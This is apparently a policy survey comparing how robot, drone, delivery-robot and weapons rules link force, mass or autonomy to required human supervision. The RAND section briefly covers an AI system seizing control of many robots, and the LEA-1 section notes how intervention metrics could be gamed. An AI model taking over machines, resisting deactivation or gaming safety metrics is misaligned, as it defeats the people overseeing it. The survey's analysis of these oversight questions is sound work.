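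Under the regulation, the machine must not run without its supervisory function, which must give the supervisor a stop control and a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing. The supervisor may use the remote commands only if they can see the working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working.

The regulation's supervision duty applies, where relevant, to autonomous mobile machinery, regardless of how hard the machine can hit someone. A small cart and a ten-tonne loader can therefore face the same requirement, and the regulation does not require closer supervision above a given mass or speed. Force still matters in the manufacturer's risk assessment, which determines how the machine detects people and how quickly it stops.

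Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, sees the regulation as a basis for robot safety that falls well short of a full law on robots. It gives designers few numbers, he explains, because European product law sets general safety requirements and lets manufacturers choose technical solutions. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard, meaning one the Union has formally recognised, are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Numerical limits on force and speed enter European law through these standards. According to IBF Solutions, the Union recognised both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under the outgoing directive on 7 September 2026.

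The EU regulation is stricter for machines that lift people. The people in or on the *carrier*, the part that supports them, must generally be able to control its movement up and down. Their controls must override any others for the same movement, except the emergency stop. Lifting machinery for goods needs overload protection only above a certain size, but machines that lift people need it at any load unless the manufacturer can show that there is no risk of overloading or tipping over.

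This rule links force to human control, because lifting a person triggers both a technical safeguard and a right of control. It would suit a platform lift better than a care robot, since a confused or very weak resident might not be able to operate the controls. The regulation allows other solutions where safety requires them. The rule does not require a carer to stand beside the bed.

The regulation's main gap is staffing. It governs how companies design and build machines, so it can require a stop function without requiring an employer to provide someone to use it. European Union member states may set their own rules to protect people while machines are in use, as long as those rules do not require changes to a machine that conflict with the regulation. The regulation may also not cover some robots at all, because it excludes many household appliances and it is unclear whether a humanoid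 that does laundry at home is one of them.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, but this duty takes effect later. In July 2026, the European Union changed the timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The requirements for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

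Those requirements will not apply directly to most AI-driven machinery. The same amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where only certain provisions apply, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It is therefore not yet known how closely a person will have to oversee an AI-driven robot arm under these rules.

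The list of requirements the Commission must carry over seems to have a weakness. It includes design requirements for high-risk AI, such as human oversight, and requirements for quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. But it omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care home could therefore use a robot designed to be stopped by a trained carer without having a duty under this law to provide one, though national workplace rules may impose that duty.

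Much will also depend on which part of the robot contains the AI. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that directly affects safety. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, AI that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient generally does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. If a language model plans a robot's chores while a conventional controller limits the robot's speed and force, the manufacturer could argue that the model has no safety role. That argument is weaker if the model can decide to pick up a kettle or lift a person, since a speed limit does not make either decision safe.

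### Drones

The Machinery Regulation excludes aircraft, and Europe regulates drones separately. The drone rules come closer to a tiered system, with physical limits at each tier and matching duties for the pilot. The main set of tiers is in the "open" category, which covers drones under 25 kg that people may fly without prior authorisation. The table shows the classes for new drones.

| EU class | Main physical limit | Distance from people not involved | What the pilot needs |
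|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | May fly over individuals, but not crowds | Knowledge of the user manual |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 J transferred to a head in a crash | No planned flight over them | Online training and a test |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | 30 m, or 5 m in a low-speed mode | The online test, practical self-training and a further written exam |
| C3 and C4 | Under 25 kg | No one at risk in the area, and 150 m from built-up areas | Online training and a test |

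The demands on the pilot rise with the drone's mass up to 4 kg and then fall. Flying a 3 kg drone near people requires more training than flying a 20 kg drone over an empty field, because distance from people makes up for some of the skill. For C2 drones, the required distance also depends on speed. The pilot must normally stay 30 m from bystanders, but may fly as close as 5 m after assessing the conditions and switching to a mode that limits speed to 3 m/s.

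The 80 J drone limit is more than 2,000 times the energy that the contact formula in the earlier example would allow for contact with a face. The robot limit is a pain limit for contact that may happen on an ordinary working day, while the drone limit is meant to reduce the severity of a rare crash. A shared scale in joules would have to state how often the contact will happen, or it would treat rare crashes and routine contact the same way.

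The pilot's role during the flight is much the same across all these classes. The pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight and be ready to take over. European rules call an operation autonomous if the pilot cannot intervene, and they do not allow that in the open category. A drone may follow a pre-programmed route, but someone has to be able to interrupt it. Live supervision is therefore the minimum control tier, even for a 200 g drone. The drone's mass does affect the pilot's training and how close the drone may come to other people.

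Riskier flights need authorisation based on a risk assessment. In the highest risk tier, drones at least three metres across that are designed to fly over crowds need certification, as some crewed aircraft do.

US drone rules use energy differently. Part 107 of the country's aviation rules covers most non-recreational drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). A pilot needs a certificate, normally has to keep the drone in sight, and may fly only one drone at a time. These duties are the same for a 300 g camera drone and a 20 kg crop sprayer.

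The rules for flying drones over people depend on mass and impact energy. A Category 1 drone may weigh at most 250 g. A Category 2 drone may not cause a worse injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds, or about 15 J. The limit for Category 3 is 25 foot-pounds, or about 34 J, but these drones may not fly over open-air gatherings. Elsewhere they may only pass over people briefly, unless the site is closed or restricted and everyone there knows about the flight. Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate. Drones in the first three categories also may not have exposed spinning parts that could cut skin. A similar condition would have been useful in the contact rules for robots holding tools.

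In this scheme, a drone's energy determines where it may fly, but the control tier stays the same. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a different model, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under it, staff would oversee largely automated aircraft instead of steering them.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Laws on delivery robots tend to use a single threshold. A robot below it may use the pavement under certain conditions, and a robot above it must stay off unless other rules permit it.

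Washington State's 2019 law covers robots that weigh less than 120 pounds (54 kg) without cargo and travel at no more than 6 miles per hour. An operator must control or monitor the robot while it is out. Japan's rules, in force since April 2023, limit robots to 120 cm in length, 70 cm in width, 120 cm in height and a speed of 6 km/h. The robot must have an emergency stop, and the company must notify the local public safety commission and operate the robot remotely. South Korea has allowed certified outdoor robots of up to 500 kg and 15 km/h on pavements since November 2023. Operators must handle the controls correctly and avoid endangering others.

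State limits on robot weight and speed vary so much that they can hardly reflect a shared view of what is safe. Pennsylvania allows 550 pounds (about 250 kg) without cargo and 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. A robot at those limits has about 3,600 J of kinetic energy, 18 times the roughly 200 J of one at Washington's limits. Both energies are far above anything in the contact rules for robot arms, so safety on the pavement depends on the robot not hitting people at all.

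Washington's law also does not distinguish between control and monitoring. A person who steers one robot and a person who watches its alerts on a screen can both satisfy it, although they belong in different control tiers. The weight and speed limits are the same whether a company assigns one driver to each robot or only monitors its fleet.

### What triggers each duty

Mass and speed appear more often than force in these rules, probably because an inspector can easily measure them. Contact force is a trigger only for the ISO robot classes, where it is one of three. European machinery law and the AI Act rely on autonomy, function and general risk, so they can cover machines not yet invented but set no numerical threshold for employers to apply.

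The duties differ just as much. Some rules require a person to hold a switch or to watch the machine throughout, while others require only training or a way to intervene. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Human duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1, Class II | Above 10 kg, 50 N or 250 mm/s | Hold an enabling device when moving the robot manually | Published 2025, voluntary |
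| ISO 10218, hand guiding | Choice of this method for a shared space | Steer the robot and hold a control | Published 2025, voluntary |
| EU Machinery Regulation, mobile machines | Autonomous movement, at any mass or speed | Supervise remotely and respond to alerts | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, lifting people | A person on the carrier | As a rule, the person lifted can control the movement | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
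| EU AI Act | High-risk use or safety role | Oversight in proportion to risk | From December 2027 or August 2028; for machinery, through rules still to come |
| EU drone rules, open category | Mass, or energy transferred to a head | Train, keep a set distance, watch and be able to intervene | In force |
| US Part 107, flights over people | Mass, or injury equivalent to about 15 J or 34 J | Certified pilot for every flight; limits on where to fly | In force |
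| Washington State delivery robots | Under 120 lb and up to 6 mph | Control or monitor the robot | In force |
| Japanese delivery robots | Size, and up to 6 km/h | Operate remotely and notify the authorities | In force |
| South Korean outdoor robots | Up to 500 kg and 15 km/h | Handle the controls correctly | In force |
| Chinese humanoid ethics standard | Intimate physical interaction | The user confirms first | Plan open for comment |
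| ISO 25785-1 | Need for active balancing | Not settled | Committee draft |

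## What do recent proposals for AI-driven robots require at each tier?

Since September 2025, companies, researchers and policy organisations have proposed schemes for AI-driven robots. The draft Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA-1:2026) comes closest to a full scale, because it limits a robot's autonomy according to how intimately the robot touches people. Neither it nor the main alternatives set force limits in newtons.

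### Contact classes and autonomy levels

Eide and Holt argue that people often confuse what a robot can do with what it has permission to do. A manufacturer can show that its robot is able to reposition a patient, but a care home still has to decide whether to allow this with its own residents and staff. Under LEA-1, the site operator and a named responsible person make that decision for one robot, one class of task and one site.

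Each authorisation, or grant, includes an autonomy level. At A0, a person drives the robot remotely. A1 is assisted execution, in which a person still directs the work. At A2, the robot does the task itself while someone supervises. At A3 and A4, the robot can work without constant observation, but only within set conditions. A5 would remove both supervision and the conditions. Eide and Holt allow no robot to qualify for A5 because they think the available evidence cannot support it.

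Recent proposals call for stronger evidence at each higher level because people have less chance to prevent harm. At A0, a robot can hurt someone only through its operator's actions. At A3, it can make errors of judgement for long periods with nobody watching, and at A4 it could do harm on a large scale before anyone can intervene.

The grant also includes a contact class, which can limit the autonomy level.

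| Contact class | Type of contact | Highest autonomy level | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | None | No limit based on contact | Depends on the autonomy level |
| C1 | Being near people and interacting with them | No limit based on contact | Depends on the autonomy level |
| C2 | Physical assistance | A2 | Live supervision |
| C3 | Clinical and other procedures on the body | A1 | Authorised healthcare staff carry out clinical acts, with the robot at most as their instrument |

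The limits for C2 and C3 apply regardless of the robot's record, so a robot that had lifted residents for years without an accident would still need a live supervisor for the next lift. Eide and Holt do not specify whether that supervisor must be in the room or may watch through a camera, which would matter if the robot got stuck while holding a resident in the air.

The A1 limit keeps a person in charge of clinical acts, but that person can still make the robot press too hard. *Physical AI* describes HOMIE, a research system in which an operator controls a humanoid with an arm exoskeleton, gloves and foot pedals. The operator gets no force feedback, so they can't easily judge how hard the robot is pushing. A remotely controlled robot that touches patients would also need its own force limit.

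### Where the robot works and how it learns

Two other parts of the grant affect how much supervision a robot needs. The first is the environment, which may be a controlled industrial site (E0), a certified institution such as a care home (E1) or a private household (E2). Evidence from a lower class does not count towards a higher one, so even a robot with a perfect record in a care home would need new evidence for a private household. That seems sensible, since a care home has staff nearby when something goes wrong and a household may have nobody.

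The second is how the robot learns. A robot can reach A4 if its software is frozen (LM0) or changes only through controlled updates (LM1). If it learns on site (LM2), the limit is A3. If it learns from a whole fleet of robots (LM3), the limit is A2, unless each site controls which changes it accepts.

Under LEA-1, a floor-cleaning robot that learns from its fleet and never touches anyone could have the same A2 limit as a robot that lifts residents but runs frozen software. Supervision therefore depends on both what a robot does to people and how far its behaviour may drift from its safety record.

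### Earning permission

A grant begins as provisional and becomes earned through supervised work. Eide and Holt give example thresholds for a robot that wants to work at A3 near people in a certified institution:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that class of task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- at least 98% "fallback integrity", a measure of how reliably the robot follows the required steps when something goes wrong
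- no unresolved incident that involved an injury or near miss

At 400 hours, this allows one intervention. After a second, the robot would need 800 hours to bring its rate down to the limit.

Wybe Labs, a company, proposed these thresholds, and nobody has validated them empirically. It also wrote the certification tests that accompany LEA-1, so it has an interest in seeing both adopted. It took comments on the draft until 30 November 2026. Eide and Holt suggest that ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on care-home robots that runs until 2029, could provide data to adjust the figures. Four hundred hours is probably not enough to reveal rare accidents.

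The required steps form a "fallback ladder", which the robot must follow whenever it meets a situation it cannot handle:

1. It secures anything it is holding.
2. It announces its status.
3. It withdraws to a safe position.
4. It notifies the responsible person.
5. It waits for a human to intervene.

If the robot gets out of trouble by luck, this counts against its fallback integrity even if nobody is hurt. If it gets into trouble fewer than 50 times, a single failure keeps it from reaching 98%.

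The ladder may conflict with the limit on interventions, because a robot that follows the ladder correctly ends up waiting for a person, and the limit allows only one intervention in 400 hours. The limit covers only interventions that the robot's own behaviour made necessary, so a blocked corridor might not count. But someone has to decide which interventions count, and a developer could improve the figures by making the robot slower to ask for help.

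### Losing permission

LEA-1 sorts incidents into three levels. An S1 incident is a procedural deviation without injury, which the care home logs and counts against the robot's fallback integrity. An S2 incident is a minor injury or a near miss and automatically suspends the grant. An S3 incident is an injury that needs treatment or any harm to a vulnerable person. It automatically revokes the grant and must be reported.

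In a care home, S3 would probably cover almost any injury to a resident. A small bruise on a resident's arm would end the robot's permission to do that task, while the same bruise on a visiting technician would only suspend that permission.

A robot also loses earned status if its performance falls below the required standard. Its grant is automatically suspended and drops by one autonomy level. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for software agents, similarly requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation before an agent gains autonomy in a skill, but removes that autonomy automatically when quality declines. This arrangement is sensible for robots too, because a mistaken promotion could injure someone, while a mistaken demotion only takes up some staff time.

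### A meal round in a care home

Eide and Holt illustrate the whole process with a robot that delivers meals in a certified care home. It works near residents without physically assisting them, and its behaviour changes only through tested software releases.

The first stage tests the AI model on Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark. Under the proposal, a model passes if it violates its safety constraints in fewer than 15% of the scenarios that involve being near residents. The leading models in related 2025 tests had more than twice that violation rate, though those scenarios were different. Even a model that passes could break a constraint in about one scenario in seven, so the later stages and the supervisor would have to catch many mistakes.

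In the second stage, an independent body tests the complete robot on eight abilities. In one test, a resident asks the robot for insulin. The robot should refuse, alert the nursing staff and record what happened, without upsetting the resident. Independent tests like this could be part of the mandatory certification that *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) recommends for AI-driven robots.

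Eide and Holt invented scores for an example robot to show how the process would work. The robot gets 920 for keeping to its safety constraints and authority, but only 720 for generalisation, its ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. The illustrative minimum for generalisation is 750, so the robot receives a conditional result despite its average of 857.

In the third stage, the care home grants the robot provisional permission at A2. If it delivers meals for four hours a day, staff would have to supervise it for 100 days to reach 400 hours. It can then move to A3 if it meets the other thresholds and raises its generalisation score to at least 750. At A3, staff no longer have to follow the robot, but someone still has to respond when it signals for help.

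That person may not see much from a distance, because the example robot relies on thermal and depth sensors to protect residents' privacy. Staff may use ordinary colour video only for a limited time to diagnose a fault. A remote supervisor might therefore see the shape of a resident on the floor but be unable to tell whether the resident is hurt.

Eide and Holt say the robot could be a wheeled machine or, after a separate evaluation, a two-legged one such as NEO. Both would be in class C1, even though the two-legged one is more likely to fall on a resident.

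### Limiting what the robot is able to do

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry mainly that an attacker, or a future AI system acting on its own, could take over large numbers of robots. A carer's supervision would then offer little protection, so they focus instead on making robots less dangerous to begin with.

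Their paper lists example policies that regulators might consider. Gardening and housekeeping robots could have speed limits to reduce the harm if they run into people. Elder-care robots could have a limited range of motion and a weaker grip so they do not pinch anyone during a lift. Robots could accept software updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Regulators could also keep AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, out of the software that controls mobile robots.

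Several of these ideas rest on the cybersecurity principle of *least functionality*, under which a system has only the features its job requires. For a robot, this covers strength and speed as well as sensors, computing power and the number of joints. A robot that does not need to handle objects should not have arms. Anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it.

The protection is strongest when the limit is physical, because an attacker who controls the software can remove a software speed limit but cannot make a small motor stronger. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

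This helps less with robots that need to be strong. A robot that can lift a resident is just as strong when it brings tea, and weakening its grip could make it drop someone. Least functionality would favour a separate lifting machine, which is safer but removes much of the reason to buy a general-purpose robot. Vermeer and colleagues accept that such restrictions have economic costs and doubt that bans would be easy to enforce.

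The limits on a robot depend on the setting. A robot vacuum should usually be allowed in homes and offices, might need extra rules near vulnerable people, and should stay out of places such as military command centres. The paper treats weaker robots and better human control as separate protections that regulators can use together, and it does not allow a robot more force in return for closer supervision.

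### Classifying the software and the body

Lawmakers who want to write such rules first need to define which robots they cover. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) offers definitions for use in legislation, based on a robot's body and its autonomy. The body may have wheels, two legs or more, and may also have one or more arms. Autonomy depends on how much of the planning the software does:

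- In a non-autonomous system, a human plans every movement, either in advance or by remote control.
- A low-autonomy system plans its own movements but chooses from sequences of actions that people have specified.
- A high-autonomy system plans the actions too. If someone tells it to load the dishwasher, it works out which items to pick up and where to put them.

New software can move a robot from one category to another. The foundation explains that a law can therefore cover robots that run high-autonomy software, robots capable of running it, or the software itself. A law that covers robots capable of running the software would prevent an update from turning an unregulated robot into a regulated one.

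The classification does not grade force, speed or mass, and it does not require anyone to supervise the robot. Its autonomy categories describe who plans the work rather than who watches it, so they differ from control tiers. A factory arm that repeats a fixed program in an empty room is non-autonomous, and so is a humanoid that a person steers from moment to moment. A lifting robot with a fixed sequence of actions could count as low-autonomy even with nobody in the building.

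Still, a legislature could use these definitions to link control to physical risk. The foundation describes two-legged robots as inherently unstable, so a law might require closer supervision of a two-legged robot with high-autonomy software. Such a law would at least account for falls, which LEA-1's contact classes do not.

Other recent classifications are less useful for determining which robots need someone close by. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which shares its acronym with Eide and Holt's proposal, considers whether an agent's actions can be undone, among other factors, but it puts autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and industrial automation in a single high-risk tier.

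*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) gives most weight to a robot's social role and treats force as only one of several measures of physical ability. A powerful industrial arm belongs in the lowest of its three tiers, while a companion robot belongs in the middle one. The paper would also give companion robots some protection against "arbitrary deactivation". A safety stop is presumably not arbitrary, but a rule on human control would have to make that clear so that carers don't hesitate to press the stop button.

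### Grading the evidence for safety

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses six levels to grade how strong the case is for trusting a robot with a particular job. Each rating applies to a specific combination of robot, task, setting and supervision, much like a LEA-1 grant. The levels are for comparing systems and are not a certification scheme.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Human role |
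|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim that the robot is trustworthy | None specified |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour | Supervise continuously |
| T2 | Selected skills with clear limits | Step in promptly when needed |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions | Respond when the robot asks for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, including recovery from foreseeable failures | No immediate response needed |
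| T5 | Continued trust as the robot and its work change | Govern changes and restrict the robot when evidence no longer supports its use |

At T1, the robot must have limits on speed, force, energy and movement that work independently of its main software. Requirements are cumulative, so these limits still apply at higher tiers. Supervision decreases because the evidence and backup systems are better, not because the robot is weaker. Doing well in one area cannot make up for doing poorly in another. A robot with a very general AI model might remain at T1 or T2 if its monitoring is poor, while a simple industrial machine could reach T4 within a tightly controlled area.

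Unlike LEA-1, Yang and colleagues set no maximum level for any type of contact. A robot that lifts people could therefore in principle reach T4 and work without anyone ready to respond immediately, while under LEA-1 it could never progress beyond supervised work.

The fixed limit seems the better choice for now. Researchers still know too little about how much force frail people can tolerate, and a supervisor can notice pain or fear that the robot's sensors miss. But a permanent limit would be hard to justify if robots working on their own eventually lifted people more safely than robots watched by a tired carer. A regulator could avoid this by setting a date to review the limit.

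Both schemes leave important figures undecided. Yang and colleagues expect standards for each field to set the thresholds for capability and acceptable risk. They also propose checks at the start of each task and during it. For example, a robot might have to slow down near a person, get extra approval before using a dangerous tool, or refuse to start after a sensor fails. These checks link physical risk to human control in a way that a single grade for the whole robot cannot.

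### Proposals that limit force itself

Some research systems set force limits directly, and their designers have tried different limits for different jobs. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) describes a method for training a humanoid's upper body to stay within an adjustable force limit. The limit changed every five seconds during training so that the robot learned to work under a range of limits. A low limit suits a hug, while a higher one allows firmer support for someone getting up from a chair.

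A force of 15 N on a patch measuring 0.5 cm by 0.5 cm would produce a pressure of 60 N/cm², half the pain limit the paper cites for the chest. This calculation covers small contact areas but not sharp tools.

*ForceHarness* (2026) shows how to place a force limit outside a general-purpose AI model. The model controls a robot arm by requesting actions such as moving, gripping or pushing. On the real arm, separate software checks each request and caps the target force at 10 to 20 N, depending on the action and task, so the protection works even if the model does not understand the limit. In one test, the arm putting down a bottle stopped 4.5 mm short of its target because the contact force had passed 8 N.

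*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes a maximum contact force that depends on the user and the context. For instance, contact near a premature baby's head or airway would require evidence specific to that baby's vulnerability. The resulting guarantee depends on the quality of the contact and injury models used.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026) proposes that as risk rises, a robot should reduce its speed, stiffness and autonomy together, and make its intentions easier to read through gaze, clearer movements, lights and sounds. People must always be able to pause it or shut it down without resistance. As in an industrial robot's manual mode, human control increases and physical limits tighten in response to the same danger, so more control does not permit more force.

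A robot carrying a resident would need an exception, because the resident could sag or slip if the robot's arms became less stiff during the lift.

Force limits like these could supply the figures missing from LEA-1's contact classes. The robot would need both a force limit and a supervisor, because a supervisor may react too late to prevent a sudden squeeze, and a force limit would not halt the robot just because a resident wants to stop.

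### If the supervisor leaves

The four main proposals differ most in what they expect when something goes wrong.

| Proposal | What it grades | Who must be available | What happens when control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eide and Holt | Contact, autonomy, setting and learning | A live supervisor for physical assistance; healthcare staff for clinical acts | The robot follows five fallback steps |
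| Vermeer and colleagues | Capability in relation to the setting | An authorised controller who can connect remotely; people who monitor crucial points in hazardous work | The robot avoids people, then critical infrastructure, then goes to a safe area |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Body form and who plans the actions | No one | Not covered |
| Yang and colleagues | Strength of the evidence for safety | A continuous supervisor at T1; someone to step in at T2 and often T3 | The response depends on the robot and task |

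LEA-1's fallback ladder is not much help if the carer walks out while a robot is lifting a resident. Its steps suit robots that carry objects, such as a meal robot that can put down its tray and back away. A robot cannot withdraw to a safe position while it is holding a resident.

RAND proposes a secure, encrypted channel through which an authorised person could take over a robot remotely. That could help if someone is watching and knows how to finish lifting a person. The proposed priorities for a malfunctioning robot start with avoiding people, which makes sense for a drone or a delivery robot but not for one already holding someone.

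Yang and colleagues come closest to an answer by listing alternatives for robots that cannot safely just stop, including stable support, safe unloading and transfer to a human. A robot lifting a resident might hold them still for a few seconds while it calls the carer, then lower them back onto the bed if nobody comes. It would have to do this without help from a remote computer, because at T4 the loss of a communication link must not disable the robot's local protection.

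Engineers would also have to decide how long the robot may keep acting on its last command. *Physical AI* explains that when the link to the task computer fails, a humanoid's body controller may still receive the information it needs to balance, but it cannot determine from that information whether the last command is still authorised or how to secure the robot's load. The robot's makers need to set an expiry time for commands and test what the robot does when they expire. For a lifting robot, those tests should include failures at every stage of the lift, since a response that is safe while the resident is still on the mattress could be dangerous once the resident is half a metre above it.

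## How much human control is required when a robot is meant to use force on people?

Limits on contact force are meant to prevent injuries, such as a care robot crushing a resident's hand, so they make little sense for a weapon designed to injure its target. Rules and proposals for armed robots depend instead on whether the target is a person or an object, whether the force is likely to kill, and who chose the target. No binding international rule sets a minimum degree of human control over autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to all of them.

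Kinetic energy would be a poor basis for such a rule. A beanbag round, which police fire to stop people without killing them, weighs about 40 g and leaves the gun at roughly 85 m/s, so it carries about 145 J, well above Europe's 80 J crash limit for small drones. Taser darts carry far less, but their electric shock can make an adult collapse, so ranking weapons by kinetic energy would place the Taser too low.

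### Matching control to the weapon

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey sorted weapons into five levels by how much a person takes part in choosing and attacking a target. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt these levels with small changes and propose rules for when each should apply.

| Level | Who chooses and attacks | Closest control tier | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
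|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human chooses the target and starts the attack | Direct control | Any lawful attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Approval of actions | Any lawful attack |
| L3 | A program chooses the target and a human must approve it | Approval of actions | By international agreement, for planned attacks on known targets, or against people where there are no civilians |
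| L4 | A program chooses and attacks while a human watches and can abort | Live supervision | By international agreement, for defence against objects only |
| L5 | A program chooses and attacks with no further human involvement | Review afterwards | Nowhere, except perhaps within very tight limits of place and time |

This scale ranks approval above live supervision, though the opposite order suits a patient lift. A weapon at L3 cannot fire until someone approves, whereas a person supervising an autonomous weapon may have only seconds to notice that it is targeting the wrong person.

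Sharkey was stricter. He thought that only L1, and possibly L2, gave a person enough opportunity to deliberate, because people asked to approve a machine's choice tend to accept it. His version of L4 gave the human a limited time to veto an attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "bridge rules", so called because they connect general legal and ethical principles to particular weapons. The "if" part of each rule describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of human control required. For instance, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a predictable setting, a person must supervise it and be able to override its choices.

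The rules treat Iron Dome and the Harpy NG differently, although both Israeli systems can select and attack targets without further human input and a simple definition of autonomy would group them together. Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It has to react fast and does not target people, so L4 could be enough. The Harpy NG can circle over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, and civilians may enter the area in that time. Because it is an offensive weapon that looks for its own targets, it would need a human to choose them.

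Higher levels of human control are the default. A state that wanted to use L3 or L4 would need other states to agree to an exception for that type of weapon and use. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend this caution by arguing that nobody can reliably predict how autonomous weapons will behave in battle. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning, swarming or long periods of circling, count in favour of L1 or L2.

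### Why a person has to be involved

Under this model, *meaningful human control* requires more than pressing a button. The person must be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, and courts must be able to hold someone criminally responsible for an unlawful attack. A human must also make the moral decision to take a life, even when the target is an enemy soldier.

Only the first of these resembles a factory supervisor's job. A perfect safety system could in theory stop a weapon from hitting the wrong target, but it would not make anyone responsible for choosing the right one. More reliable technology might therefore justify less human control over a robot that lifts patients, but it would not automatically do so for weapons.

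Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss one critic of the moral argument, Burri, who compares an autonomous weapon attacking a lawful target to a lion hunting its prey and sees no disrespect in either. They reply that checking whether a target is lawful is different from weighing the value of a human life. Someone who rejects this reply could still support human control for safety and accountability, but would have less reason to insist on it if the machines improved.

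The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that autonomous weapons might improve a great deal. An autonomous weapon does not feel fear or anger, and its makers could program it to hold fire when a soldier would not. Arkin also acknowledged "daunting problems", particularly in teaching machines to tell targets from civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that present and foreseeable systems cannot match a well-trained, conscientious soldier in many situations.

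They also reject the idea of one level of control for every weapon. The Dutch government had proposed that commanders could exercise enough control when planning an attack. This works reasonably well for a fixed target such as a bunker, but a weapon that searches for targets after launch may encounter people the planners never considered. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would prohibit missile defences that few people object to.

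The British Brimstone missile is harder to classify. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that a person has drawn on a map. The operator believes the box contains valid targets, but the missile picks which ones to hit. An earlier version had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite this as evidence that even military users have doubts about limited autonomy in attack.

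The weakest part of the model may be its exception for places without civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the high seas and deserts as examples, but fishing crews, herders and migrants cross them. At L3, a person would still have to approve each target but might look less carefully after being told the area was empty.

### Limits set before launch

Human control does not have to mean watching the weapon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), start from the fact that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Controls should make up for that uncertainty, and they propose three kinds:

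- *Limits on the weapon's use* restrict its task and types of target, how long and where it operates, and the effects it can have. They also include ways to deactivate it.
- *Limits on the environment* keep civilians out of the area, or confine the weapon to places where there are none.
- *Human–machine interaction* lets a person supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

Factories combine the same kinds of control through speed limits, fences and enabling devices. An army cannot fence off a battlefield as easily, because the people inside it move and the enemy tries to surprise them.

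Boulanin and colleagues say the user of an autonomous weapon needs "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack and must be able to limit them as the law requires. Suppose a navy launches a drone that can attack only radar transmitters, within a five-kilometre square of open sea, for the next 20 minutes. Its user can be far more certain of the effects than the user of a drone that spends a day searching a province for vehicles to attack, even if nobody supervises either drone. Boulanin and colleagues call for a combination of controls, and add that ethical concerns may require further limits on weapons that target people.

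There is still dispute over how far restricting a robot to a small area and a short time can replace supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept such limits without supervision only if they are so strict that a person has in effect chosen the target. For example, a person who fires several missiles at one identified line of tanks has chosen to destroy those tanks, even though the missiles divide the targets among themselves.

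### What the US directive requires

The most detailed national policy in this area is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires every system to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some weapons also need approval from senior officials. It does not assign a control tier to each weapon.

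The directive divides weapons into three categories. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates this with having a human in the loop. An *operator-supervised* weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

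Under the version issued in January 2023, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The main exemptions depend on the type of force and target:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt whether or not they are lethal, provided that they do not pick new targets if they lose contact with the operator.
- Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations.
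- Autonomous weapons are exempt when they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming electronics.

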